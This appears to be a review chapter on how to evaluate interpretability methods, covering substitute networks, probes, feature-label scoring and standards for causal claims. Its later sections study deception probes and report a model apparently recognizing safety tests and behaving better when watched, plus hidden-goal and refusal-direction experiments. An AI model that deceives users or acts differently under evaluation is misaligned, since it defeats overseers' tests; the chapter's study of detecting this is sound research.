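People who study neural networks often draw comparisons with biology. An overview on Neuronpedia, by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations, compares AI models to living organisms because nobody deliberately programmed their mechanisms. Šekrst and Geld more specifically compare the transcoder, a substitute network, to a model organism, such as the mouse that a biologist studies to learn about people. In both cases, researchers draw conclusions about one thing by studying a more manageable one that they take to be similar. Šekrst and Geld say people often question this similarity and seldom test it.

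Inferring from a substitute network to its target is like inferring from mice to humans, but the grounds for expecting similarity are different. Mice and humans inherited much of their biology from a common ancestor, which gives biologists some reason to expect similarities they haven't yet measured. A transcoder's features have no shared history with the target's MLPs. They resemble the MLPs as far as training made them do so, and training rewarded only accurate outputs and sparse activity. The attention heads are an exception because the substitute uses the target's own.

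The possible tests also differ. Interpretability researchers can run almost any experiment on the target, whereas a toxicologist can't give people a suspected poison to find out whether a result from mice carries over. In the "Sacramento" test, researchers used the target to check a result from the substitute. The charge that people rarely test the similarity is unfair to Ameisen and colleagues, who made the same changes in both networks and published the unflattering results. Šekrst and Geld also write that a transcoder counts as faithful if its outputs match the original's, but Ameisen and colleagues treat a match in outputs and a match in mechanism as separate questions.

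The San Francisco Bay Model is a closer comparison. The Corps of Engineers built it to imitate one particular bay and adjusted its copper strips until the water matched recorded tides, although the bay itself contains no copper strips. The error corrections in an attribution graph serve a similar purpose, but researchers set them again for every prompt, as if the engineers had moved the strips each day to fit that day's tide. Interpretability researchers can also make a change in the original network and then undo it, which the Corps could not do with a dam in the real bay.

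Many commercial language models are closed, meaning that outsiders can't see their activations, so researchers study an open model and hope that the findings carry over. The open model is closer to a true model organism. It usually has a similar architecture to the closed model and learned from similar text, though it isn't a copy. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured how reliable such inferences are. They gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages and recorded how strongly each model favored "yes", and how that changed when they removed one sentence at a time.

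For each pair of models, *r*² is the share of the variation in one model's results explained by a straight-line fit to the other's. The median *r*² was 0.72 for the answers but only 0.45 for the effects of removing sentences. Models that gave the same answer often differed in which sentences affected it.

Part of the agreement on answers arises because any two competent models will say "yes" to roughly the same questions. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, Chlenski and colleagues found an *r*² of 0.66 over all questions, but 0.42 for questions whose correct answer was "true" and 0.35 for those whose correct answer was "false". On questions that both models got right, the overall pattern reversed, and the models agreed more about the sentences than about the strength of their answers.

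Chlenski and colleagues also compared the internals of the five open models they could inspect and found very similar average attention patterns, with a median *r*² of 0.90. But one model's attention to a sentence was almost no help in predicting how much removing that sentence would change another model's answer. Two networks can therefore be very similar on an internal measurement that is only weakly related to what determines their answers.

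Closely related models agreed better, as the comparison with biology suggests. Removing sentences had the most similar effects in Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.3-70B, two versions of the same model, with an *r*² of 0.83. But models in the same family did not always agree. The answers from the smallest Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters, agreed poorly with those of every other model, including the larger Qwens.

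## Testing explanations that are meant to predict

Someone who only wants to know when a network will make mistakes doesn't need an explanation that matches the network's parts. A predictive model is a weaker claim about the network than a stand-in model, but it still needs testing, and it needs different tests.

Suppose a hospital's chatbot answers questions about medicines, and an engineer trains a probe on its activations to predict which answers will be wrong. She first has to define "wrong", for example as a dose outside the range in the hospital's reference book, so that she can't change the definition after seeing the results. She also has to state what the predictions cover, such as English questions about doses for adults.

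She then tests the probe on held-out questions, which played no part in building it, including the choice of layer and alarm threshold. If she tries twenty layers and reports the one with the best test result, the test questions are no longer held out. A random split can also make the test too easy. If the data contain ten rewordings of one question about ibuprofen and seven of them end up in the training set, the probe may get the other three right just by recognizing ibuprofen.

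Even a clean held-out test shows only that the probe works on more questions of the same kind. Patients misspell drug names, write in Spanish and ask about drugs that came out last month, so the engineer also needs to test the probe under changed conditions. If it fails on Spanish questions, the hospital learns not to rely on it for those, though the failure doesn't refute a claim about English questions.

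She should also compare the probe with simpler predictors, or baselines, including some that don't use the network's internals. Two examples are the probability the chatbot assigns to its own answer and a classifier given only the question. If the classifier does as well as the probe, the forecasts may still be useful, but looking inside the network has not improved them.

### Base rates and calibration

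Say the probe catches 95% of wrong answers and flags only 1% of right ones, and one answer in 1,000 is wrong. Of 100,000 answers, 100 are wrong, and the probe catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 right answers, which is 999. The share of its alarms that are right is

95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 8.7%

Common measures of performance hide this problem. The probe classifies 99.0% of answers correctly, but predicting "right" every time would be correct for 99.9%. Researchers often report the AUC instead, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. This probe's AUC is 0.97 if ties count as half. It would still be 0.97 if half of all answers were wrong, because the AUC doesn't depend on how common wrong answers are.

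For half of the alarms to be right, the engineer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to just under 0.1% without missing more mistakes. A rate that low is also hard to measure, because a test with 10,000 correct answers would produce only about ten false alarms.

Whether a precision of 8.7% is good enough depends on what happens to the flagged answers. Pharmacists who check only those answers would read 1,094 instead of 100,000 and find 95 of the 100 mistakes. A system that blocked every flagged answer would block more than ten correct answers for each mistake.

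The engineer may want the probe to give a probability instead of an alarm. Its probabilities are calibrated if, among all the answers given an 80% probability of being wrong, about 80% are wrong. The AUC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on how the answers are ranked, and halving every probability leaves the ranking unchanged. A calibrated probe can easily become miscalibrated when conditions change. If the engineer calibrated it on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a 95% probability of being wrong means odds of 19 to 1. In the hospital, where right answers outnumber wrong ones by 999 to 1, the same evidence gives odds of 19 to 999, or a probability of about 1.9%.

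### Scoring labels by what they predict

A label for a neuron or feature is a small predictive model. A feature labeled "names of medicines" should be active on "ibuprofen" and inactive on "bicycle".

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) scored labels for neurons by how well they predicted the neurons' activations. They gave GPT-4 texts with a neuron's activation on each token, and GPT-4 wrote a label. GPT-4 then used the label to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a text, a test called simulation. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 if the label doesn't help.

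The researchers did this for all 307,200 neurons of the largest GPT-2 model. Just over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring label only describes a correlation and might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. In a stricter test, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found that even the labels with the most confident scores had high error rates, and that intervening on the neurons had little or none of the effect the labels implied.

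Simulation takes a lot of compute, so many researchers now use two tests that need less, both from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024). In *detection*, a language model reads a label and a text and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in the text. In *fuzzing*, which Heap and colleagues used, the model judges whether marked tokens fit the label. Fuzzing scores agreed best with human ratings of the labels, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.59 for detection.

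Paulo and colleagues also found that labels based only on a feature's strongest activations were less accurate for its weaker ones. A researcher who tests such a label only on strong activations will miss this drop in accuracy. Even from a label that covers the weaker activations, researchers may learn little about what the feature does. One feature in Google's Gemma 2 has an effect that is easy to describe, since it makes the model produce words about reputation. But the texts that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6.

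The choice of measure can also favor the wrong label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active on pets. The test pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Share of active pictures that fit the label | Share of fitting pictures that are active | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
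| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The overlap is the number of pictures that activate the neuron and fit the label, divided by the number that do at least one of these. Many studies showed people only the pictures that most activated a neuron and asked whether the label fitted. This measures the first column, where "animal" scores as well as "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by making correct labels too narrow or too broad and checking whether the score fell, and only five passed. AUC failed, and so did correlation on the mixture of top-activating and random texts that Bills and colleagues used.

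### Unstable scores and shortcuts

Scores for the same feature can also vary widely. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features at a time in two language models. They varied the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the language model that wrote the labels and the wording of the labels. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of sparse autoencoder did.

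When new examples were drawn from the same collection, the ten features with the best simulation scores overlapped with the previous top ten about as much as two random sets of ten would. For 250 features, that is an average of 0.4 features in common. Someone who selects the ten "most interpretable" features for closer study may therefore be choosing almost at random. The average score over all features was much more stable, so a paper that reports only averages doesn't show this instability.

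A scorer may even do well without reading the label. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, stores the results of many fuzzing tests. Its examples of active features are 17 tokens long and centered on the strongest activation, which is therefore nearly always on the ninth token. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tested a rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. The rule's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and inactive examples) was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

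Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the code. If the marks on inactive examples were in random positions instead, the rule would score 0.880 and no longer be clearly ahead. There is also little sign that the language models used this shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few examples where it gave the wrong answer. But a score of 0.838 is weak evidence for a label if a rule that ignores the label might score higher.

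Chen then removed the shortcut by cutting natural texts at random points. On these texts, one commercial model's predictions from the labels had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations. Shuffled labels, which serve as a control like the random networks in other tests, gave a correlation of 0.013, and the best rule based on position gave 0.015. The labels therefore help predict activations, but they leave most of the variation unexplained.

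Testing on more texts from the same source can't always distinguish between two labels. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation network whose training data include no female doctors and no men in other jobs. In such data, the labels "doctor" and "male" would both perfectly predict the activity of a neuron that makes the network choose masculine words in Spanish. Only "doctor" would suggest that the network infers gender from profession. To choose between the labels, a researcher needs sentences about female doctors or men in other jobs.

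### Sparse-autoencoder probes and plain probes

If the features of a sparse autoencoder correspond to real concepts, a probe that uses a few of them might need less data than an ordinary probe, or be misled less by noise. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page. They mainly used the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

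For each task, the researchers selected the 16 or 128 sparse-autoencoder features whose average activity differed most between the two classes, and trained a simple classifier, or probe, on them. The baselines were five standard methods that used the network's activations directly. The researchers then measured whether adding the sparse-autoencoder probes to the baselines would improve results on separate test data for a practitioner who chooses whichever method does best on validation data. This is fairer than picking the best of many autoencoders after seeing the test results.

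With plenty of data, the practitioner would choose a sparse-autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and having that option would make the average result slightly worse. The probes did not improve the average result when training data were scarce or one class was much rarer than the other. The researchers also flipped some of the training labels at random and compared one sparse-autoencoder probe directly with plain logistic regression, which did better on average.

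The sparse-autoencoder probes didn't do better under changed conditions either. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room" in a sentence, a single feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations. The feature was strongly active on the English phrase but inactive on the French one, so its label, "mentions of living rooms", was too broad. Removing other features with apparently irrelevant labels made the probe only slightly more reliable in French.

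The baselines matter as much as the autoencoders here. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found a small advantage for sparse-autoencoder probes that combined information from all the tokens of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues combined tokens in this way, the share of comparisons their sparse-autoencoder probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the plain probes still used only the last token. When the researchers added a plain probe that also combined tokens, the share fell to 8.7%.

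These results are evidence against one use of sparse autoencoders in two language models. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a network's true concepts might give a probe only a small advantage, so the results don't show whether the features are real. The features were also easy to inspect, which helped the researchers find a flaw in one dataset. A feature that distinguished AI-written from human-written text with an AUC of 0.82 responded mainly to punctuation. In that dataset, AI texts more often ended with a period and human texts with a space. A held-out test set from the same source would have had the same flaw. The researchers could also find the flaw with a plain probe, by checking which tokens in other texts gave the highest scores.

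### Information the network doesn't use

Networks can carry information they don't use, because training penalizes wrong outputs but usually doesn't penalize extra information about the inputs. Hu and colleagues cite experiments by Elazar and colleagues in which a probe's accuracy at detecting a property didn't reliably indicate how important that property was for the network's behavior.

In the small network, for example, the idle unit *h*3 copies the input *a*. Suppose the other input, *b*, happens to be 0 in all our data. The output then equals *a*, so *h*3 predicts it perfectly.

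The predictive claim that *h*3 matches the output whenever *b* is 0 is true. But changing *h*3 has no effect, so the stand-in claim that the network produces its output from *h*3 is false.

A forecast based on *h*3 can fail when conditions change. If *b* is 1 in the new data, the output is 1 only when *a* is 0, and the forecast is always wrong. The network instead uses the difference *h*1 − *h*2, which equals the output in both cases.

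The hospital's probe could work in the same way as *h*3. The chatbot's activations may encode how rare a drug is without the chatbot using this information to choose a dose. If the chatbot makes more mistakes about rare drugs, rarity will still help predict mistakes. But erasing the information wouldn't correct any answers, and the probe's predictions may stop working if the developers retrain the chatbot on more texts about rare drugs.

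### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether information a network uses predicts its mistakes more reliably than other information. They gave Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct five kinds of task, including identifying indirect objects and judging whether a price falls within a range. They then changed details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the currency format, choosing changes that made the model less accurate. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

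Their main method, *counterfactual simulation*, starts from an algorithm that earlier researchers proposed and tested. For indirect objects, the algorithm has a variable for whether the right name comes first or second, and distributed alignment search finds where the model stores it. Suppose the model answers a new sentence with the second name. The researchers copy the stored value from this sentence into several ordinary sentences the model answered correctly. If the value clearly encodes "second", the model should now complete each of these with that sentence's second name. The more consistently this happens, the higher the method's estimate of the probability that the original answer is right.

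The table gives the AUC for predicting whether an answer is right under five of the ten changed conditions. "Confidence" is the best AUC obtained from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. The two probes were trained on examples of right and wrong answers and differ only in which activations they use.

| Task and change | Confidence | Probe on the prompt's last token | Probe on the algorithm's variable | Counterfactual simulation |
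|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price ranges, new currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Indirect objects, names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.997 |
| Factual recall, another language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Factual recall, different examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice, distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed conditions. On familiar inputs, the differences were smaller, and counterfactual simulation sometimes did worse than another method. For price ranges in the usual format, the probe on the last token scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.91. Anyone who had tested only on familiar inputs would have chosen the probe, but its score fell to 0.63 with the new currency format.

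The two probe columns give a cleaner comparison than counterfactual simulation, which differs from the probes both in what it reads and in running the network many times with swapped values. Reading the algorithm's variable instead of the last token helped in the first four rows but made no difference for multiple choice. The proposed algorithm for those questions covers little more than their format, since the subjects range from law to algebra. The variable's probe also did worse in one condition not listed here. On reworded indirect-object sentences, it scored 0.67, while a probe on activations outside the variable scored 0.75.

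The method needs no examples of wrong answers, which helps when mistakes are rare, but it multiplies the number of times the network has to run. A user also can't tell from its AUC how many alarms would be false. The model was still right 91% of the time with the new currency format, so a user would see far fewer wrong answers than in an equal mix of right and wrong ones.

### Whether reliable prediction needs a mechanism

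A predictive model doesn't need to describe a mechanism to be good within its stated range. Its forecasts only need to come true often enough, which anyone can check by comparing them with the network's behavior. The truth table of the small network contains no mechanism and makes no mistakes, and the confidence scores in Huang and colleagues' experiments did well on several tasks without any study of the network's internals.

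Deciding on the range is difficult. A test on last year's questions supports forecasts for this year's only if the two are alike in the ways that matter, and we can't learn what those ways are from the forecasts alone. In the small network, knowing that *h*3 has no connection to the output gives us a reason to distrust it as a predictor before *b* changes. Without that knowledge, we would have to wait for the forecasts to fail or think of testing *b* = 1.

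The opposite argument, that only a correct mechanism predicts reliably when conditions change, is too strong, though Huang and colleagues' results give it some support. The reasoning behind it is that a correlation holds after a change only if whatever produces it still operates, and a correct mechanism describes what produces the behavior. But the rival rule for the small network describes the wrong parts and still predicts every output whether *b* is 0 or 1. A predictor fitted to data from enough varied conditions can also work in all of them without describing any mechanism.

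A correct account of part of a mechanism also does not guarantee good forecasts. Huang and colleagues found variables in early layers that strongly affected the model's answers but predicted its mistakes poorly. They suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not it answers correctly. A researcher could therefore describe such a step perfectly and still not know when a later step will fail. A network may also switch to a different mechanism on unfamiliar inputs, and an accurate description of the old one would then give wrong forecasts.

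The evidence better supports a weaker version of the argument, that forecasts under new conditions are safer when based on information the network uses than on information that only correlates with the right answers. If the hospital's engineer finds that the chatbot uses the activations her probe reads, she has some reason to expect the probe to work on Spanish questions, but she still has to test it on them.

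## Matching the claim to the evidence

The hospital's engineer can claim that her probe predicts the chatbot's mistakes, or that it reads something the chatbot uses to choose its answers. The two claims need different evidence. Four papers from 2025 and 2026 propose general standards for how much a result supports. They agree that a claim must be falsifiable, but disagree about whether good predictions are enough and how much simplicity counts in an explanation's favor.

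A made-up case helps to compare them. Researchers ask a chatbot 1,000 factual questions, telling it to answer half of them honestly and to deceive the user on the rest. An answer counts as deceptive if it would lead the user to believe something that the chatbot denies when someone asks it neutrally. The researchers record the activations *h* just before each answer begins, subtract the average for honest answers from the average for deceptive ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction *d*, and each answer then has a score:

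*s* = *d*·*h*

Honest answers score 1 on average, and deceptive answers score 5. The researchers want to announce that they have found where the chatbot represents deception.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such claims with a ladder that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for causal questions. It has three rungs:

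- *Association*: do high scores go with deceptive answers?
- *Intervention*: does changing the score change how often the chatbot deceives?
- *Counterfactual*: would this particular deceptive answer have been honest if its score had been lower?

Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one. To test for an association, researchers compare *p*(deceptive | *s* = 1) with the overall rate of deception. To test an intervention, they compare the overall rate with *p*(deceptive | do(*s* = 1)), where "do" means that they set the score by hand instead of waiting for a question that produces it. If the score only records that the prompt contained the word "deceive", high scores will be associated with deception, but setting the score won't change the rate of deception.

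Joshi and colleagues treat interventional evidence as evidence about an average over prompts. Opposite effects on different prompts can cancel out in that average. Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers are deceptive, and an intervention makes 100 of these honest but makes 100 honest ones deceptive. The average effect is zero, although the intervention changed 200 answers.

Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for claims about activations. A doctor can't find out how a treated patient would have fared without the drug, but a researcher can rerun the network on the same prompt, with the same random draws, and change only the score. Rerunning the network isn't enough to settle a counterfactual about a concept, such as whether the chatbot would have told the truth if it had not intended to deceive, because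 researchers first have to establish which activations correspond to the intention. One of the open questions Joshi and colleagues list is when activation patching in a transformer answers a true counterfactual question.

Evidence from the right rung can still fit several explanations. Joshi and colleagues give the example of texts in which sentiment and topic always change together. A method that learns from such texts can't separate the two, however well it fits them. In the 1,000 questions, deception and the instruction to deceive nearly always occur together, so *d* may encode either. More questions of the same kind won't show which. The researchers need cases in which the chatbot deceives without an instruction, and cases in which it ignores an instruction to deceive.

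Joshi and colleagues also checked 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers, comparing what each method can establish with what the wording suggests. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supports. Typical examples were calling the result of activation patching "the circuit" and writing that a network "encodes" whatever a probe can read from it. The figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which Joshi and colleagues place on the counterfactual rung but many researchers use to mean only that the information is present. Joshi and colleagues therefore call the gaps between wording and method "potential", so the audit is better evidence of ambiguous wording than of false claims.

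### Principles for inferring a mechanism

Hu and colleagues divide the route to a mechanism by what researchers claim about the parts, whereas the ladder divides it by the kind of question. They propose six principles:

- *Measurement*: ask how far a result depends on the way researchers measured it.
- *Object*: treat the choice of a neuron, direction or circuit as the unit of explanation as a hypothesis.
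- *Use*: distinguish information that is present from information that later computations use.
- *Role*: distinguish the fact that a part matters from what the part does.
- *Organization*: find out how the parts depend on one another.
- *Invariance*: find out what stays the same across conditions and networks, then reconsider the choice of object.

The principle about objects applies to *d*. The researchers found a direction because their method can only find directions. Deception might instead involve a group of directions, or a circuit that no single direction summarizes. Hu and colleagues cite a parallel from the prefrontal cortex, where experimenters could still decode a task's variables from a population of neurons after excluding every neuron selective for them. A search limited to selective neurons would have missed the information in the rest of the population.

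Their example of organization comes from mice planning a movement. Activity in a region on each side of the brain predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced the region on one side, its activity pattern soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides, the pattern had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. This suggests that either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Researchers who find two deception directions in different parts of a chatbot could run the same pair of experiments.

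Searching for invariants can change the unit of explanation. Hu and colleagues cite a comparison of independently trained sparse autoencoders in which individual features were sometimes unstable but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. In such cases, a claim about the subspace would be safer than a claim about one feature.

The principles of use and role both require interventions, so they are on the same rung of the ladder, but they differ in how much the researcher predicts. A researcher tests use by predicting that changing *s* will change the answers, and tests a role by predicting that changing *s* will change whether the chatbot deceives, but not which facts it can recall.

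### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims

Lee and colleagues want interpretability to become a way of evaluating networks, alongside tests of their outputs. They argue that its claims must first meet three scientific standards. A claim is falsifiable if some test could show it to be wrong. It is reproducible if repeated analyses find the same mechanism and the interpretation still holds on unfamiliar inputs. It is predictive if it forecasts what the network will do in untested conditions.

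They grade four families of methods, and none meets all three standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model is a network that must base its answer on concepts labeled by experts, such as signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray. An expert can correct a concept and see whether the answer improves, but the labels rarely transfer to other tasks. "Attention" means heatmaps of the words a network attends to, which help researchers form ideas but don't commit them to a testable claim. Sparse autoencoders score lower on reproducibility because their features depend on the training text. In one case, a feature for refusing requests, found using chat-formatted text, did not carry over to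 ordinary web text.

The main text gives no scoring rule for these grades, and grading a method for falsifiability is odd because researchers can use any method to make vague or testable claims. For example, "This head chooses 'Mary' because it attends to 'Mary'" is a claim about attention that researchers can test by changing where the head attends. The grades are best read as a judgment about how researchers usually use each method.

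Reproducing a result doesn't show which explanation of it is right. The researchers might get the same *d* from 1,000 new questions and still not know whether it encodes deception or the instruction. Both explanations could fit, just as "doctor" and "male" both fitted the neuron in Lee and colleagues' translation example.

### Explanatory virtues

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) ask which of two competing explanations to prefer. Both explanations must first meet the four conditions in their definition of mechanistic interpretability, including that they give a step-by-step causal account. Ayonrinde and Jaburi then compare them on about a dozen "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science, which they take as signs that an explanation is true.

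Several of these are probabilities. The *accuracy* of an explanation *E* is the probability it gives to the data that researchers used to develop it, and its *fruitfulness* is the probability it gives to later data. *Co-explanation* measures how well it connects observations with each other. For two observations,

co-explanation = log₂ [*p*(*x*₁, *x*₂ | *E*) / (*p*(*x*₁ | *E*) · *p*(*x*₂ | *E*))]

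Suppose an explanation implies that the chatbot will deceive the user on both of two rewordings of a question or on neither, with equal probability. Each deception has a probability of 0.5, and the probability of both is also 0.5. If both occur, co-explanation is log₂ (0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5)) = 1 bit. For an explanation that implies the deceptions are independent, co-explanation is 0.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider three virtues most important for choosing between explanations: simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would increase

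log₂ *p*(data | *E*) − *k*(*E*)

where *k* measures the explanation's complexity in bits. Suppose the rule "a score above 3 means deception" fails on jokes, and adding "except in jokes" costs 20 bits. If the exception makes the data 2³⁰ times as probable, it gains 30 bits and the edited rule is better. If it gains only 5 bits, it isn't worth adding. The formula penalizes researchers who rescue a failing explanation with one exception after another.

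These virtues explain why a complete record of a network's calculations is not a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that such a record is valid and perfectly accurate. But it is as complicated as the network and predicts nothing new.

They also assess four kinds of method. Grouping a network's inputs into clusters fails the causal condition. Sparse autoencoders make it too easy to add features when an explanation falls short. Circuits are causal, but researchers usually study them one task at a time, without general laws about which circuits to expect. *Compact proofs* do best. To make one, a researcher turns an explanation into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for the network. For a network that adds numbers modulo 113, the researcher could prove a minimum by brute force, running the network on all 12,769 pairs of numbers. A good explanation should allow a much shorter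 proof of nearly the same minimum. Nobody yet knows how to get informative results this way for much larger networks.

### Where the standards conflict

The four papers lead to different judgments of a deception probe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would not accept it as a valid mechanistic explanation, because it gives no causal steps. Joshi and colleagues would accept it as evidence of an association, and Lee and colleagues give probes their only "yes" for reproducibility. They disagree partly about what "mechanistic" means. A company that wants to flag deceptive answers has no reason to reject a working detector just because it doesn't qualify as an explanation.

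Researchers disagree more substantially about simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think a simpler explanation is more likely to be true, other things being equal. Joshi and colleagues point out that many sparse autoencoders can be about equally sparse and accurate while dividing the activations differently, so low error and sparsity don't establish that the features are real. Simplicity could still be a reason to test one explanation before another, but it can't replace the test. In the small networks where researchers listed every circuit, simplicity didn't single out one explanation.

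Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations that appeal to general laws about neural networks. They contrast physics with a biologist who names every beetle in a forest without learning how the species evolved. Hu and colleagues likewise look for what stays the same across networks. Generality is a sensible aim for the field but too strict a test for a single claim. A claim that one chatbot has a direction that carries its decisions to deceive can be true even if no other network has such a direction.

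The ladder and the principles from Hu and colleagues are the most useful of these proposals for deciding what researchers may claim, because they show which experiment is missing. The virtues are more useful for comparing two explanations that have passed the same experiments.

### Four claims about the deception direction

The table applies these standards to *d*, from the least ambitious claim to the most ambitious.

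| Claim | Evidence needed | Result that would refute it | Overstatement to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score predicts deception in a stated range of conversations | With the threshold fixed in advance, it detects several kinds of held-out deception, with an acceptable number of false alarms at realistic rates of deception | It does no better than guessing within the range | "The chatbot represents deception here" |
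| The chatbot uses the direction | Swapping scores between honest and deceptive runs changes how often it deceives, and equally large changes in random directions don't | Swaps have no effect on individual answers, even with backup pathways disabled | "This is the chatbot's deception mechanism" |
| The direction carries the decision to deceive | Swaps change whether it deceives but not which facts it can recall or which instructions it can repeat | Swaps also change its recall, or scores from harmless fiction have the same effect as scores from deception | "The chatbot wants to deceive us" |
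| The direction belongs to a described mechanism | Researchers identify the parts that set and read the score, and correctly predict swaps at each step, including swaps for which rival mechanisms predict something else | Cutting a connection that the description requires has no effect, or a rival predicts the swaps better | "This is how chatbots deceive" |

The last three claims build on each other. Describing a mechanism means assigning roles to its parts, and a part can't help produce an answer unless the network uses it. But a network can use a direction that predicts deception poorly, for example because a later step often cancels its effect.

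To support the predictive claim, the researchers have to test *d* outside the conditions in which they found it. They could use conversations in which the chatbot, without being told to, deceives a user to finish a task. They also need a baseline, such as a classifier that reads only the conversation.

A swap takes the score from a source run and puts it into a base run:

*h*′ = *h* + (*s*source − *s*base)*d*

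If the base has a score of 5 and the source a score of 1, swapping in the source's score adds −4*d* and gives a score that the chatbot actually reaches. Steering by adding −20*d* would instead lower the score from 5 to −15, which may never occur in a real conversation. Steering might therefore make the chatbot honest without revealing how it normally works. A swap within the usual range is better evidence that the chatbot normally uses *d*, though it can still activate a dormant pathway.

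Testing the role requires examples that separate deception from falsehood. An honest mistake is false but not deceptive. "I haven't had a drink today", from someone who drank until just before midnight last night, is true but deceptive. A line written for a villain in a play may be false without deceiving anyone. If *d* carries the decision to deceive, its score should be high for the misleading truth and low for the mistake and the play. This pattern would show only an association, so the researchers also need to swap scores between conversations. Inserting the score from a misleading truth into an otherwise honest conversation should make the chatbot deceive, while inserting the score from the play should not.

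The researchers might propose a full mechanism in which one part retrieves the true answer, another sets the score from the situation, and a later one reads the score and determines what the model asserts. Geiger and colleagues' causal abstraction tests whether swaps in the network have the same effects as matching swaps in such a description, and Palumbo and colleagues give axioms for checking its individual steps. Even a correct description may cover only one way of deceiving, since a chatbot that misleads a user by leaving something out may never use this mechanism.

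### Whether usefulness should decide

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (late 2025) describes how the company's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now judges its work by *proxy tasks*, which are measurable tasks on current networks that stand in for a larger goal. It recommends trying the simplest method first, even if it isn't mechanistic, and developing new methods only when simple ones fail.

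Its main example is a problem Anthropic had when testing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behavior in existing tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because it had become better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers had repaired a test that no longer worked, even though their understanding of the model was very incomplete.

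Still, the 8% is informative only if the intervention made the model less able to recognize tests. The intervention might instead have damaged the model and made it misbehave more in general. Checking which of these happened is the kind of task Google DeepMind calls a core difficulty of such projects. In the deception table's terms, this is a question about a direction's role, so even this practical success depends partly on a causal claim.

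Google DeepMind also warns against relying on a poor proxy. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. Joshi and colleagues object on similar grounds to judging interpretability only by its usefulness. They argue that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. Google DeepMind addresses the same danger less formally, advising researchers to look for ways the proxy and the goal could diverge and to test on different data. Joshi and colleagues also want researchers to state in advance which assumption has to hold for the method to keep working.

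The two positions differ less than they seem to, because Google DeepMind counts some tests of understanding as proxy tasks. In one, researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to discover it. In another, a researcher predicts that removing a direction will stop a model from refusing harmful requests, and then removes it. The swaps in the deception table would also qualify. The team rejects measuring progress by quantities such as the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder when nobody knows how small the error has to be for the autoencoder to be useful.

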